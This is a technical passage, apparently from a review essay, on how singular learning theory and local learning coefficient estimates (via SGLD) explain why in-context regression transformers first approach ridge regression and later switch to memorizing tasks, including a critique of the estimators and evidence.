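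If a and b are both positive, the first term favours ridge and the second favours dMMSE. Because n grows faster than log n, dMMSE must eventually win. The odds are even when

n / log n = b / a.

For n above 3, n/log n increases with n, so it reaches each value only once and the crossover is unique. If b is negative, dMMSE has both the lower LLC and the lower loss, so the posterior favours it at every n above 1.

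Suppose, for illustration, that the loss gap is 0.01 and the LLC gap is 50. Then b/a = 5,000, and the crossover comes at n ≈ 54,500, since 54,500/ln(54,500) ≈ 5,000. The log-odds in favour of ridge are 335 after 1,000 examples, peak at 376 after 5,000, then fall to 41 at 50,000 and −50 at 60,000. Near the crossover, the probability of the ridge region falls from 99% to 1% over about 1,000 examples, assuming these are the only two regions. This Bayesian change is much more abrupt than the slow drift away from ridge in trained transformers.

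Halving the loss gap to 0.005 moves the crossover to about 116,700 examples, slightly more than double. Doubling the LLC gap instead has the same effect, because the crossover depends only on the ratio of the two gaps.

### A network small enough to check

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested the crossover formula on a network small enough to sample its posterior. The network, which has twelve weights and six biases, compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Only one input is nonzero at a time. The weights assign each input a vector in the plane, and in the best solutions these vectors point to the corners of a regular polygon. A hexagon represents all six inputs, while a pentagon represents only five.

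Half the parameter count is 9 for both solutions. The hexagon can rotate without changing the loss, so it has one free direction and an LLC of 17/2 = 8.5. In the pentagon, the two weights and the bias of the ignored input can also vary, so its LLC is 14/2 = 7. The pentagon's loss is 0.0687 and the hexagon's is 0.0482. The LLC gap is 1.5 and the loss gap is 0.0206, so the crossover calculated from the two leading terms is at about n = 445.

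Chen and colleagues also included a constant term from the prior. Their prior was a Gaussian centred on zero, so the hexagon's larger weights add about 2.75 to its free energy relative to the pentagon's. This moves the predicted crossover to n = 601. When they sampled from the posterior, using ten data sets at each n, the samples shifted from the pentagon to the hexagon between n = 600 and n = 700.

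This is good evidence that the formula can work at realistic sample sizes, at least in a model with 18 parameters. But the lower-order terms still matter. Including them moved the crossover by about a third here, and for another pair of polygons the same correction moved it from 327 to 380. In the made-up example above, a constant of 100 in favour of ridge would move the crossover from 54,500 to about 65,500. At very small n such constants can decide the outcome, and Chen and colleagues could not tell whether some of their earliest transitions exist in the posterior.

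### Low, intermediate and high task diversity

Carroll and colleagues apply the formula to in-context regression by asking how the two gaps change with M. As M grows, the loss gap should shrink because dMMSE approaches ridge, and the LLC gap should widen because dMMSE has to encode more tasks while ridge stays the same. The pentagon and hexagon suggest a crude estimate of how fast the LLC gap widens. If fixing one number adds 1/2 to the LLC, then storing one more eight-dimensional task adds 4. A transformer need not store its tasks so neatly, so this estimate explains why the gap should widen better than it explains by how much.

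Their explanation has three cases:

- At low M, dMMSE has a much lower loss than ridge and also a lower LLC, since a few stored tasks are simpler to implement than a regression algorithm. The posterior never favours ridge, and training should go straight to dMMSE.
- At intermediate M, dMMSE still has the lower loss but now has the higher LLC. The posterior favours ridge at first and dMMSE later. Training should head towards ridge and then turn, and the turn should come later as M grows, because b/a increases.
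- At high M, dMMSE has only a slightly lower loss and a much higher LLC. The crossover lies so far out that training should reach ridge and end before there is any reason to leave.

Between these cases the posterior's preference is weaker, so Carroll and colleagues expect the dynamics to change gradually with M.

If b is zero, the formula reduces to the explanation from accuracy alone, and the posterior favours dMMSE at every n. If a is zero, it reduces to the explanation from simplicity alone, and the posterior always favours ridge. When both gaps are positive, the log n term dominates early and the n term dominates late, so the same formula explains why ridge appears first and why dMMSE later replaces it. The switch happens as data accumulate, with no change in the training objective.

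To leading order, the posterior can move to a solution with lower loss only if that solution has a higher LLC; if the LLC were lower too, the posterior would have favoured it from the start. A measurement showing that dMMSE has the lower LLC at intermediate M would therefore count heavily against this explanation. For the same reason, the loss and LLC terms cannot explain "grokking", in which a network first memorizes its training data and later switches to a simpler general solution with the same loss. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the lower-order terms might account for such cases.

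Transformers in this setting seem to begin with a third solution, predicting roughly zero for every context, which needs almost no structure but has a high loss. Chen and colleagues show that in a series of Bayesian transitions, each step must reduce the loss by less per unit of added LLC than the step before. Ridge can therefore appear between the zero predictor and dMMSE only if the step from zero to ridge reduces the loss by more per unit of added LLC than the step from ridge to dMMSE. Otherwise the posterior goes directly from zero to dMMSE. This gives networks trained on few tasks a second way to skip ridge, even if dMMSE is slightly more complex than ridge.

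The high-M case makes a demand that simple arithmetic can check. Near a minimum the loss grows at most quadratically, so the LLC never exceeds d/2, about 1.3 million for Carroll and colleagues' network. Their runs used about 154 million sequences. For the posterior still to favour ridge after that many, the loss gap must be below

1.3 million × log(154 million) / 154 million ≈ 0.16,

even if the LLC gap is as large as it could possibly be and squared error serves as the loss. The network with 362 tasks ended near ridge, but the ideal loss gap at M = 362 is probably larger than 0.16. With five, six or seven pairs in the context, ridge leaves at least three, two or one of the eight directions at zero, while dMMSE has usually found the right task. Those three positions alone make the average gap roughly 0.3. A gap of that size puts the crossover at no more than about 80 million sequences, halfway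 through the run, and the factor of 64 from the likelihood would bring it forward much further.

If each training sequence counts as one Bayesian sample and the network can reach dMMSE's loss, the formula therefore does not predict that ridge survives at 362 tasks. Either the tradeoff shifts more slowly during training than the number of sequences implies, or the network cannot approximate dMMSE well enough to get the full reduction in loss. The order of the three cases does not depend on the exact value of n, and Carroll and colleagues offer only a qualitative explanation.

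### Assumptions to test

Applying Watanabe's expansion to these transformers rests on several claims that the theorem does not supply:

- Both solutions exist as local minima of the training loss. At finite M ridge is not the best predictor, so a parameter that implements it might have a downhill path towards dMMSE. In that case it would not be the minimum of its own region, and the expansion would not apply to it. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the solutions shaping the path are the ones at which their networks finish training.
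- The lower-order terms cancel, or at least differ by too little to change the order of events. The polygon network shows that they can move a crossover noticeably, and nobody has calculated them for a transformer.
- The number of examples is large enough for the expansion to be accurate. A crossover is a statement about finite n, whereas the theorem describes the limit.
- Training time acts like sample size. Gradient descent follows a single path through parameter space and does not sample from a posterior, so a region with more posterior probability need not be one that training can reach. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) describe the link between Bayesian transitions and the stages of gradient training in transformers as conjectural. Chen and colleagues, for their part, never saw gradient training make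 the move from pentagon to hexagon that they found in the posterior.

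## Estimating the local learning coefficient of a trained transformer

Carroll and colleagues could compute the losses of ridge and dMMSE directly from their formulas, but not their LLCs, because an LLC is defined at a point in parameter space and a formula has no parameter space until someone implements it in an architecture. Even within one architecture, different parameter settings can implement the same function but have different LLCs. For example, the model f(x) = a·b²·x predicts zero everywhere both at a = 0, b = 1 and at a = 1, b = 0. If zero is the correct output and x has variance 1, the loss is a²b⁴. It grows like a² near the first setting, where the LLC is 1/2, and like b⁴ near the second, where the LLC is 1/4.

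Carroll and colleagues therefore estimated the LLC at the final parameters of each trained network. Networks trained on few tasks served as proxies for dMMSE, and those trained on many tasks as proxies for ridge. No network trained on many tasks ended near dMMSE, so this method gives no LLC for dMMSE at high M, where the theory requires it to be much higher than ridge's.

### The average rise in loss

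Nobody can measure low-loss volumes directly in 2.65 million dimensions, but an average over nearby parameters gives the same information. For a region around the trained parameters w*, the volume argument behind the free energy formula gives

∫ exp(−t·[L(w) − L(w*)]) dw ≈ C·t^(−λ)

when t is large and the multiplicity is 1. Take the negative logarithm of both sides and differentiate with respect to t. The right-hand side becomes λ/t. The left-hand side becomes the average of L(w) − L(w*) over parameters drawn with probability density proportional to exp(−t·L(w)). Multiplying by t gives

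λ ≈ t × (average rise in loss).

For the loss w², that density is a Gaussian with variance 1/(2t), so the average rise in loss is 1/(2t), and multiplying by t gives 1/2. For w⁴, the average rise is 1/(4t), which gives 1/4. Both values match the LLCs calculated from volumes.

The estimator of Lau and colleagues has the same form:

λ̂ = nβ·(E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*)).

The product nβ takes the place of t, where n is the number of examples and β, the inverse temperature, reduces the weight the posterior gives them. Lau and colleagues derived the formula from a theorem of Watanabe's. If β = 1/log n, the posterior average of n·Lₙ(w) has the same n and log n terms as the free energy. Subtracting n·Lₙ(w*) leaves λ·log n, and dividing by log n leaves λ.

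### The localized posterior

The average has to cover the neighbourhood of one trained network, not the whole parameter space. Lau and colleagues therefore draw parameters from the density

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|²),

which they call a localized posterior; physicists would call it a Gibbs distribution. The first term favours low loss. The second is a tether to w*, and a larger γ makes it tighter. If γ is too large, the tether overwhelms the loss and the estimate no longer reflects the shape of the landscape. If it is too small, the sample can drift into a region with lower loss than w*, which can make the estimate negative. Watanabe's theorem assumes a bounded region, whereas this tether only discourages distant parameters. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the result carries over for suitable γ, but they have not proved it.

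A larger nβ confines the sample to parameters with lower loss, which brings the estimate closer to the limit in the LLC's definition. The theorem sets nβ to n/log n. Carroll and colleagues used 154 million sequences in each training run, for which n/log n is about 8 million, but they set nβ to 30, which equals n/log n for about 150 sequences. At that setting, an LLC estimate of 30 would mean that the sampled networks' squared error is on average 1.0 higher than the trained network's. This difference is eight times the label noise variance, so the estimate describes a fairly wide neighbourhood around the trained network.

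How much this matters depends on the geometry. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) calculated that even perfect sampling at nβ = 10,000 would give an estimate of 0.43 for the loss w₁²w₂², whose LLC is 1/2. The shortfall comes from the logarithmic factor in the volume of the low-loss region, and it shrinks slowly as nβ grows.

### Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics

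Nobody can draw directly from this density for a transformer. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) does so approximately, by adding random noise to gradient descent. Each step changes the parameters by

Δw = −(ε/2)·[nβ·∇Lₘ(w) + γ·(w − w*)] + noise,

where Lₘ is the loss on a random batch of m sequences, and the noise on each parameter is Gaussian with mean zero and variance ε. The gradient pushes the parameters towards lower loss, the tether pulls them towards w*, and the noise spreads them out. For small enough steps, the balance among the three should reproduce the localized posterior. The full procedure is:

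1. Start a chain of steps at w*.
2. At each step, draw a batch, record the loss on it, and update the parameters.
3. Discard the early steps, called the burn-in, during which the loss is still rising from its starting value.
4. Average the recorded losses over the remaining steps, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.
5. Run several independent chains and average their results.

Carroll and colleagues used the same settings for every network:

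| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chains | 8 | Number of independent repeats |
| Burn-in | 2,500 steps | Time allowed for the loss to level off |
| Draws | 1,500 per chain | Number of losses averaged |
| nβ | 30 | How strongly the sample favours low loss |
| Step size ε | 0.00005 | Size of both the gradient step and the noise |
| Localization γ | 0.01 | Strength of the pull towards w* |
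| Batch | 1,024 sequences | Noise in each loss and gradient |

With these values, each step is an ordinary gradient step with a learning rate of 0.00075, plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.007 on every parameter. The tether hardly matters. On its own, it would let each parameter spread to a standard deviation of 10, but only after millions of steps. In 4,000 steps, the noise moves a parameter by about 0.45 along a direction in which the loss is flat, so the sample stays local in such directions because the chain is short, not because of γ. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) write that a central question in explaining why these methods work is what determines the region a chain covers in practice.

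### Choosing the step size

Lau and colleagues found the step size ε to be the most important setting. When ε is too small, the chain ends before it has spread far enough, and the estimate is too low. When ε is too large, the steps overshoot, so the estimate is too high or the chain diverges. Between these extremes, the estimate should barely depend on ε over some range, which appears as a plateau when the estimate is plotted against ε.

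Carroll and colleagues looked for this plateau by trying a grid of values for ε and nβ on a few training runs and checkpoints, using shorter chains of 500 burn-in steps and 1,000 draws. Among the combinations on the plateau, they chose the largest nβ, to get as close as possible to n/log n, and then the largest ε, to keep the chains short. They call the result a compromise because they wanted to compare all the networks on equal terms, and no single setting was best for every network.

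Raising nβ to the theorem's value of 8 million would have been impractical. Stability depends on the product of nβ and the step size ε, so ε would have had to shrink by a factor of about 270,000, and the chains would have needed many more steps to cover the same distance.

A plateau rules out one source of error, but the estimate can still be biased. Cai calculated exactly how finite steps affect the estimate for the loss w². At a moderate step size the estimator gives 0.526 instead of 0.5, and doubling the step size raises this to 0.556. Directions in which the loss rises very gently can cause the opposite error. If they contribute almost nothing at any step size in the sweep, the plot can look flat while the estimate is too low.

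### Did the chains converge?

How long a chain must run depends on the curvature of the loss. After s steps, a direction with second derivative h contributes ½(1 − exp(−ε·nβ·h·s)) to the estimate, which approaches 1/2 as s grows. With Carroll and colleagues' settings, the contribution at the end of the burn-in is 98% of its final value for h = 1 but only 31% for h = 0.1.

To check for remaining trends, Carroll and colleagues compared the mean of the first 10% of the draws with the mean of the last 50%. The difference was under 1% of the overall mean at 16 of 25 checkpoints and under 2% at 22 of them. The Geweke diagnostic compares the same two means but measures the difference against the random variation in the draws. Values between −2 and 2 usually indicate that the burn-in was long enough, and most of their chains gave values far outside that range. They disregarded these results, arguing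 that the draws cluster so tightly that the test flags trends too small to matter.

That is a reasonable argument about the size of the drift within 1,500 draws, but it doesn't show that the drift would have stopped there. Lau and colleagues warn that the loss trace should be flat, because even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. Also, if the percentages refer to the sampled loss, as the paper's use of loss traces suggests, the relative error in the LLC is larger than they indicate, since the LLC depends only on the rise above the starting loss. For example, if the loss starts at 2 and the draws average 3, a 1% drift in the loss is 3% of the rise.

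The clearest exceptions were the final checkpoints of networks trained on few tasks, which had visibly not converged. The LLC estimates for dMMSE come from these networks. If their losses were still rising, the estimates are too low and make dMMSE at low M look simpler than it is. This error would favour the theory, which predicts that dMMSE is simpler than ridge at low M. It would also raise the M at which dMMSE's estimated LLC overtakes ridge's. But it cannot explain why dMMSE's estimated LLC is higher than ridge's at intermediate M, because it would lower dMMSE's estimate.

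### Noise and the starting loss

The estimator multiplies any error in the loss at w* by nβ. One of Cai's simulations used the lowest noisy loss along the chain in place of the true minimum. At nβ = 10,000, an error of about 0.001 added roughly 10 to an estimate that should have been near 0.5. At nβ = 30, the same error would add only 0.03, so Carroll and colleagues' low setting makes the estimate less sensitive to this error.

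The starting loss is a bigger problem when w* is not a minimum. If the loss is linear with gradient g, perfect sampling would give an estimate of −(nβ)²·|g|²/γ. This is negative and depends on γ, although a linear loss has no minimum and therefore no LLC. Cai saw this problem while training five small networks to recognize handwritten digits. The estimates averaged about −3,200 after the first pass through the data and became positive only around the ninth. Estimates from the middle of training therefore don't mean the same thing as estimates at a minimum. Carroll and colleagues' fully trained networks should be less affected, except possibly those trained on 182 and 256 tasks, whose losses were still falling when training stopped.

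An alternative estimator, which Cai takes from Imai, multiplies the variance of the sampled losses by (nβ)² and needs no starting loss. However, the variance includes noise from the random choice of batches. Cai's correction evaluates each sampled network on several batches, estimates this noise from how much the results differ, and subtracts it. For the loss w², this lowered the estimate from 6.8 to 0.58. In the digit networks, batch noise made up 78% of the uncorrected estimate after 40 passes through the data. Between passes 40 and 100, the uncorrected estimate fell in all five networks, while the corrected one rose. Carroll and colleagues used the average loss, so this particular bias does not affect their estimates. Still, sampling noise can reverse an apparent trend in complexity, at least in the one small architecture Cai tested.

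### Accuracy where the true value is known

Diagnostics can reveal a bad sampling chain, but confirming that an estimate is right requires a model whose LLC is already known. The main test cases are deep linear networks, whose exact LLCs mathematicians recently derived. Their minima are highly degenerate because many combinations of layer weights give the same overall matrix.

Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on 545 randomly generated networks of this kind, with about a thousand to 100 million parameters. The estimates closely followed the theoretical values at every size, including when ordinary training had found the minimum. For networks with a million parameters or more, they ran 50,000 steps and discarded the first 90%. Carroll and colleagues ran only 4,000 steps on networks with 2.65 million parameters. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the theoretical value in this test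 was the lowest LLC of any optimal parameter, which is only a lower bound on the LLC at the parameter being sampled.

Hitchcock and Hoogland built a stricter benchmark by generating optimal parameters whose exact LLCs they could calculate. These included the most degenerate optimal points in networks of roughly 100,000 to 100 million parameters, and less degenerate ones in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters. They compared plain SGLD, which Carroll and colleagues used, with four other samplers.

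Plain SGLD was accurate at the less degenerate points but consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones. In the larger networks, its average error was near zero only at step sizes where many of its chains diverged. Two variants that adapt the step size for each parameter gave good estimates over a wider range of step sizes, although their estimates were somewhat too high at the less degenerate points. Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried SGLD and one of these variants on attention heads in a small language model, where the true LLC is unknown. When the step size was too large, the adaptive method failed visibly, but plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values with no sign of failure.

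There is also no proof that SGLD works here. The existing guarantees hold only if the gradient grows slowly enough away from a minimum. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers its gradient grows too fast. The evidence for the absolute accuracy of LLC estimates is therefore experimental, and most of it comes from networks much simpler than transformers.

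Ranking networks by complexity requires less accurate estimates, because an error shared by all of them does not change their order. Lau and colleagues could not check their estimates for ResNet18, an image classifier, against true values, but higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each consistently gave lower LLCs and higher test accuracy, with five random seeds per setting. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested rankings against known values by counting how many pairs of deep linear networks each sampler put in the right order. The adaptive samplers again did better than plain SGLD over a wider range of step sizes.

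Carroll and colleagues used the same settings for every network, which preserves the ranking of their LLCs only if the estimation error is similar for all of them. The benchmark suggests the error may differ, because plain SGLD's error depended on how degenerate the minimum was, and ridge and dMMSE should differ in degeneracy. If transformers behave like deep linear networks, SGLD would underestimate the simpler solution's LLC more, which would exaggerate the difference between the two LLCs without reversing their order. This would distort a calculated crossover time but would not change the prediction of which solution comes first.

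The LLC also depends on the data distribution, which changes with the number of training tasks, M. The theory compares ridge and dMMSE on the same data, but the ridge estimate comes from networks trained on far more tasks. Carroll and colleagues' comparison therefore assumes that ridge's LLC is about the same with few tasks as with many.

### Exact results for attention

For some parts of a transformer, algebra can replace sampling. Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, studied one attention head with every other parameter frozen. The head's query and key matrices each have d rows and k columns, and the cancelling changes to queries and keys described earlier give k² free directions. If the product of the two matrices has the largest possible rank, k, the LLC of this part of the network is

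(2dk − k²)/2,

or half the number of parameters minus half the number of free directions. With the dimensions of Carroll and colleagues' network, d = 512 and k = 128, this is 57,344, compared with 65,536 for half the parameter count. Across all eight heads, the symmetry would lower the upper limit on the whole network's LLC by only about 5%.

The formula requires every change to the product to alter some attention weights. The first layer of Carroll and colleagues' network cannot meet this condition. Its inputs combine nine-number tokens with 32 position vectors, so they span only a small part of the 512 dimensions, and many changes to the product have no effect. The result also applies only to one component, with everything else held fixed. Researchers also estimate such restricted LLCs by sampling to follow individual attention heads during training, but these estimates do not give the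 LLC of the whole network.

*Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) measures single degenerate directions in a trained network without sampling. The method moves the parameters a distance s along a candidate direction and records how quickly the Fisher information grows. If the loss rises as s^(2k), where k is now an integer describing how flat the loss is, the Fisher information grows as s^(2k−2). Its growth rate therefore gives k, and the direction's own coefficient is 1/(2k). Along a symmetry, the Fisher information stays near zero. In a transformer block where theory predicted k = 2, the method estimated k as 1.95.

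This distinguishes directions in which the loss rises slowly from those in which it doesn't rise at all, which a single LLC estimate cannot do. Getting a total LLC from these measurements also requires knowing how the directions combine. The coefficients of independent directions add, but where the sets of minima cross, as in w₁²w₂², only the smallest coefficient counts. Shirodkar could work this out for simple models with known answers, but for most trained networks sampling remains the only way to estimate the total.

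## What the complexity measurements confirm

Carroll and colleagues tested their explanation by measuring loss and LLC in fully trained networks. If the explanation is correct, the loss gap between ridge and dMMSE should shrink as M grows, while dMMSE's LLC should rise. dMMSE's LLC should also begin to exceed ridge's at about the M where networks start to approach ridge before memorizing.

### The loss gap

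Loss was measured for the ridge and dMMSE formulas on sequences from each training distribution. The trained networks were also evaluated, because a transformer may not be able to reproduce either formula. The difference in loss between the formulas shrank as M grew. On each side of the task diversity threshold, the networks' losses were close to the loss of the predictor they resembled.

The shrinking gap follows from the convergence of dMMSE to ridge, so no experiment could have contradicted it. The trained networks' losses are more informative because they test whether a memorizing solution with low loss exists, as the explanation assumes. A two-layer transformer might have been too small to store 128 tasks accurately, but the losses show that such a solution does exist in this architecture for up to 128 tasks. No network reached one above the threshold, so its existence there is an assumption.

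The loss gap shrinks slowly as the number of tasks, M, grows. With eight dimensions and this much noise, one labelled example rules out roughly seven-eighths of the wrong tasks, so when M quadruples, dMMSE needs only about two-thirds of an example more to identify the right task. By a rough calculation, increasing M from 32 to 128 lowers the average loss gap from about 1.7 to about 1.4.

### The LLC at the end of training

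The LLC estimates come from trained networks used as proxies for the two solutions. The proxy for ridge is the network trained on a fresh Gaussian task for every sequence (M = ∞).

With few tasks, the estimated LLC was below the ridge reference. It rose with M and crossed the reference as transient ridge began. At high M, the estimates converged to the reference value. Carroll and colleagues found a similar pattern in their three smaller architectures, comparing each with its own M = ∞ network.

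The LLC therefore rises and then falls as M increases. It fell back to ridge's value once the networks stopped memorizing, which suggests that the estimate depends on the kind of solution a network has found. If it measured only how varied the training data were, it should have kept rising, because 32,768 tasks are more varied than 64.

The convergence at high M is a weak test of the explanation, though. Those networks behave like the M = ∞ network and trained on nearly the same distribution, so their complexity should be about equal under any sensible measure. The crossing is a stronger test because, although memorizing more tasks should require more complexity under almost any definition, the estimator doesn't guarantee that this complexity will pass ridge's near the onset of transience. If the crossing had come at 128 tasks, the explanation would have failed for the networks trained on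 16 to 90.

The match can only be approximate, because transience sets in gradually between about 6 and 16 tasks and the posterior can skip ridge even when dMMSE is slightly more complex.

### The plateau above 32 tasks

The estimated LLC of dMMSE stopped rising above M = 32, which Carroll and colleagues call surprising. A network that memorizes 128 tasks has to store 96 more task vectors than one that memorizes 32. By the crude count of 4 per stored task, the LLC should have risen by 384.

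They suggest that the trained networks may approximate dMMSE only incompletely. A network that stores a blurred or partial version of its task list could have a lower LLC than one that stores the whole list accurately. If so, the true LLC of dMMSE keeps rising, and the LLCs measured from the trained networks underestimate it. But the networks' losses limit how incomplete the approximation can be, since they were close to the ideal predictor's for up to 128 tasks.

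The estimator might also be too coarse to detect the extra tasks. At nβ = 30, an LLC estimate of 50 would mean that the sampled networks' average loss was 1.7 above the trained network's, which is as large as the gap between ridge and dMMSE at 32 tasks. If the estimates were that high, many of the sampled networks would make little accurate use of the task list, and a longer list might not change their average loss much. Repeating the measurement at a higher nβ would help distinguish the two possibilities.

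The plateau matters most for the timing of the switch. In the Bayesian formula, the crossover depends on the LLC gap divided by the loss gap. If the LLC gap is constant from 32 to 128 tasks, only the shrinking loss gap can delay the crossover, and its fall from 1.7 to 1.4 delays it by roughly a fifth. The measured critical time rose more than fourfold, from 3,180 steps to 14,700. So the networks moved away from ridge later at higher M, as the explanation requires, but the measured LLCs account for very little of the delay. Either the memorizing solution's true LLC keeps growing, or something other than this ratio determines the timing. Carroll and colleagues make only qualitative predictions, so the mismatch doesn't contradict their claims.

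### Comparisons that the test leaves out

The explanation divides task diversity into three ranges, and the evidence gets thinner as M grows.

| Task diversity | dMMSE compared with ridge, as the explanation requires | Evidence from trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Much lower loss, lower LLC | Agrees on both, although some sampling chains had not converged |
| Intermediate | Lower loss, higher LLC | Agrees on both, with the M = ∞ network standing in for ridge |
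| High | Slightly lower loss, much higher LLC | Loss gap from the formulas only; no estimate of dMMSE's LLC |

The required LLC gap is an extrapolation at high M, because no network trained at high M ended near dMMSE. The estimates from smaller M offer little support for it, since they had levelled off at 32.

The gap at intermediate M is less obvious. The network trained on 64 tasks was most like ridge at step 9,200 and became less like it afterward. Explaining that change with the theory requires the LLC of the ridge-like solution that this network had reached or was approaching. But the reference value comes from a different network, trained on different data for 150,000 steps, and networks with the same predictions can have different LLCs.

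The extra training also matters, because between step 9,200 and step 150,000 a network can reorganize its parameters while its predictions on ordinary inputs hardly change. An earlier experiment with the same kind of network suggests that this can lower the LLC considerably.

### LLC changes in a network with nothing to memorize

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the LLC throughout training in a transformer with about 50,000 parameters. Each sequence used a new task drawn from a Gaussian, so ridge was the best possible predictor and there was no fixed set of tasks to memorize. Changes in the network's LLC therefore can't be due to a switch from ridge to dMMSE, which makes the run a useful baseline for networks that do switch.

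Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC to divide training into stages. In Bayesian inference, the posterior can concentrate around one solution for a while before moving to another, so they expected the LLC to level off briefly between changes. They estimated it at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve lightly, and placed a boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of training time was close to zero. Then they looked for changes in the network's behaviour and internal structure within each stage.

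| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learns to predict about zero for every context |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to use the examples in the context |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Many weights before the output go to zero |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The collapse spreads to earlier layers |
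| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None found |

Predicting zero is the best a network can do without using the context, because the average task is zero. Just after the end of LR1, the mean squared prediction fell to 0.1, slightly below the noise variance of 0.125. During LR2, the network learned in-context regression, and its LLC rose by far more than in any other stage. In both stages the loss fell and the LLC rose, as expected under internal model selection.

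The next two stages don't fit that pattern, because the loss and the LLC both fell. To leading order, a Bayesian posterior would have preferred a solution with lower loss and lower LLC from the beginning. Hoogland and colleagues note that the lower-order terms can also affect which solution the posterior prefers. Or gradient descent might need a long time to reach a solution that the posterior would have favoured all along. In either case, the two leading terms of the formula cannot explain these 280,000 training steps.

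#### The collapse of the layer-normalization weights

Hoogland and colleagues trace part of the fall in LLC to layer normalization, a standard transformer component. It rescales the network's internal vector, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight before passing the result to the next component. When one of these weights is zero, that coordinate's value is not passed on.

During LR3 and LR4, a large fraction of the weights in the final layer normalization went to zero. The weights that turn the internal vector into a prediction collapsed at the same time, and the prediction came to depend on only a few of that vector's coordinates. In LR4 the collapse spread to earlier layers, especially to the layer normalization before the first attention block. Other parts of the network had already begun to simplify near the end of LR2, when the embeddings, which convert inputs and positions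 into internal vectors, began to concentrate in fewer dimensions and several attention heads settled on patterns that did not depend on the input.

Once the network ignores a coordinate, parameters that act only through that coordinate can change without affecting the output. Each such parameter lowers the LLC by 1/2 if changing it used to raise the loss quadratically. The LLC falls by 56.4 in total over the two stages, as it would if about 113 of these parameters stopped affecting the output. This is consistent with the collapse causing the fall, but Hoogland and colleagues only conjecture that it explains part of it.

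The network's behaviour also changed. Its predictions kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on inputs much larger than those in the training data (more than about three times the usual variance). So the "ridge solution" at step 40,000 was not quite the same function as the one at step 320,000.

This complicates the ridge reference in the comparison with dMMSE. From the end of LR2 to the end of training, the LLC fell by about 53, nearly a third of what it had gained in the first two stages. If something similar happened in the larger M = ∞ network of Carroll and colleagues, its final LLC is lower than that of a network that has only just learned ridge. The LLC gap at the switch could then be smaller than the gap they measured at the end of training, or have the opposite sign. Their dMMSE networks also trained to the end and went through a late decline in LLC, so comparing final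 values treats the two solutions alike, but a network at its critical time has not reached either final solution.

#### How reliable the stages are

Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages when they repeated the training with other random seeds. The LLC is defined for a negative log-likelihood, but their training loss adds up errors on overlapping parts of the same sequence. They also tried a loss that met the definition, and it made no significant difference to the estimates.

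Measures based on second derivatives did not show the same boundaries. The theory gives reason to expect this, because these measures miss differences between degenerate directions that the LLC captures.

However, the LLC can also fall while a model is building new structure, so it does not cleanly separate learning from simplification. In the same paper, a language model with about three million parameters went through five stages. The LLC rose by 26.4 while the model learned which words tend to follow which, and by 22.5 while it learned common longer phrases. It then fell by 1.57 while the model was building attention heads that attend to the previous word, which it later used for in-context learning. Hoogland and colleagues do not explain this decline.

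### LLC curves in networks that switch

Carroll and colleagues applied the same method to their own networks, estimating the LLC at checkpoints throughout training for every M. Except for those trained on very few tasks, all the networks had an early plateau, perhaps while they predicted zero, and a later decline in LLC. The networks trained on many tasks followed the M = ∞ curve throughout.

At intermediate M, the curves departed from that baseline in two ways:

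- For some of the lower intermediate values of M, the LLC spiked at around the critical time, when out-of-distribution loss was lowest.
- For higher intermediate values, the spike was weaker or absent. The LLC still appeared to be above the baseline, and it was still higher at the end of training.

The LLC spikes are the most direct evidence for the explanation because they occur within a single network as it switches solutions. When a network leaves a simple ridge-like solution for a more complex memorizing one, its LLC should rise as its out-of-distribution loss begins to climb. Comparing measurements within one network also holds the architecture, data and training history fixed, unlike the end-of-training test.

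Complexity estimates taken mid-training tend to be too low when the loss still slopes downward at the network's current weights. This bias would tend to hide a rise in complexity during the switch, so it probably didn't cause the spikes. It could help explain why some networks showed no spike.

Carroll and colleagues offer a different explanation for the missing spikes. At higher M, the critical time comes later, near or during the general decline in LLC, so the curve would show only the sum of the rise from the switch and the fall from the decline. They suspect that this decline reflects the same kind of weight collapse as in the smaller network, and propose finding a way to prevent the collapse so that any rise from the switch would be visible on its own.

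That is plausible, but it makes the prediction difficult to test at the values of M where the detour through ridge is clearest. A missing spike would not count against the explanation, even though a visible one would support it. The elevated LLC that remains when spikes are absent is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the network has become more complex than one trained on fresh tasks, not that the increase happened when the network left ridge.

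The learning rate may also have affected these curves. It was still rising when the networks began to diverge from ridge, and probably when the general decline began. Higher learning rates lowered the LLC in Lau and colleagues' image classifier, so part of the decline here might come from the training schedule. Repeating a few runs at a constant learning rate would show how much.

### Whether final or intermediate solutions govern training

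The end-of-training test assumes that the solutions that influence a network's path through training are the ones where networks finish. Under this assumption, a network trained on 64 tasks first moves towards the ridge solution, where the M = ∞ network finishes, and then towards the dMMSE solution, where it finishes itself. The relevant LLCs are therefore those of the two networks at the end of training.

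A network can still change in important ways after it learns ridge or dMMSE, as the collapse stages illustrate. Carroll and colleagues also consider an alternative in which the network first approaches an early version of ridge, switches to an early version of dMMSE, and only later simplifies into its final form. In that case, a tradeoff between the two early versions produced the switch, and nobody has measured the LLC of either.

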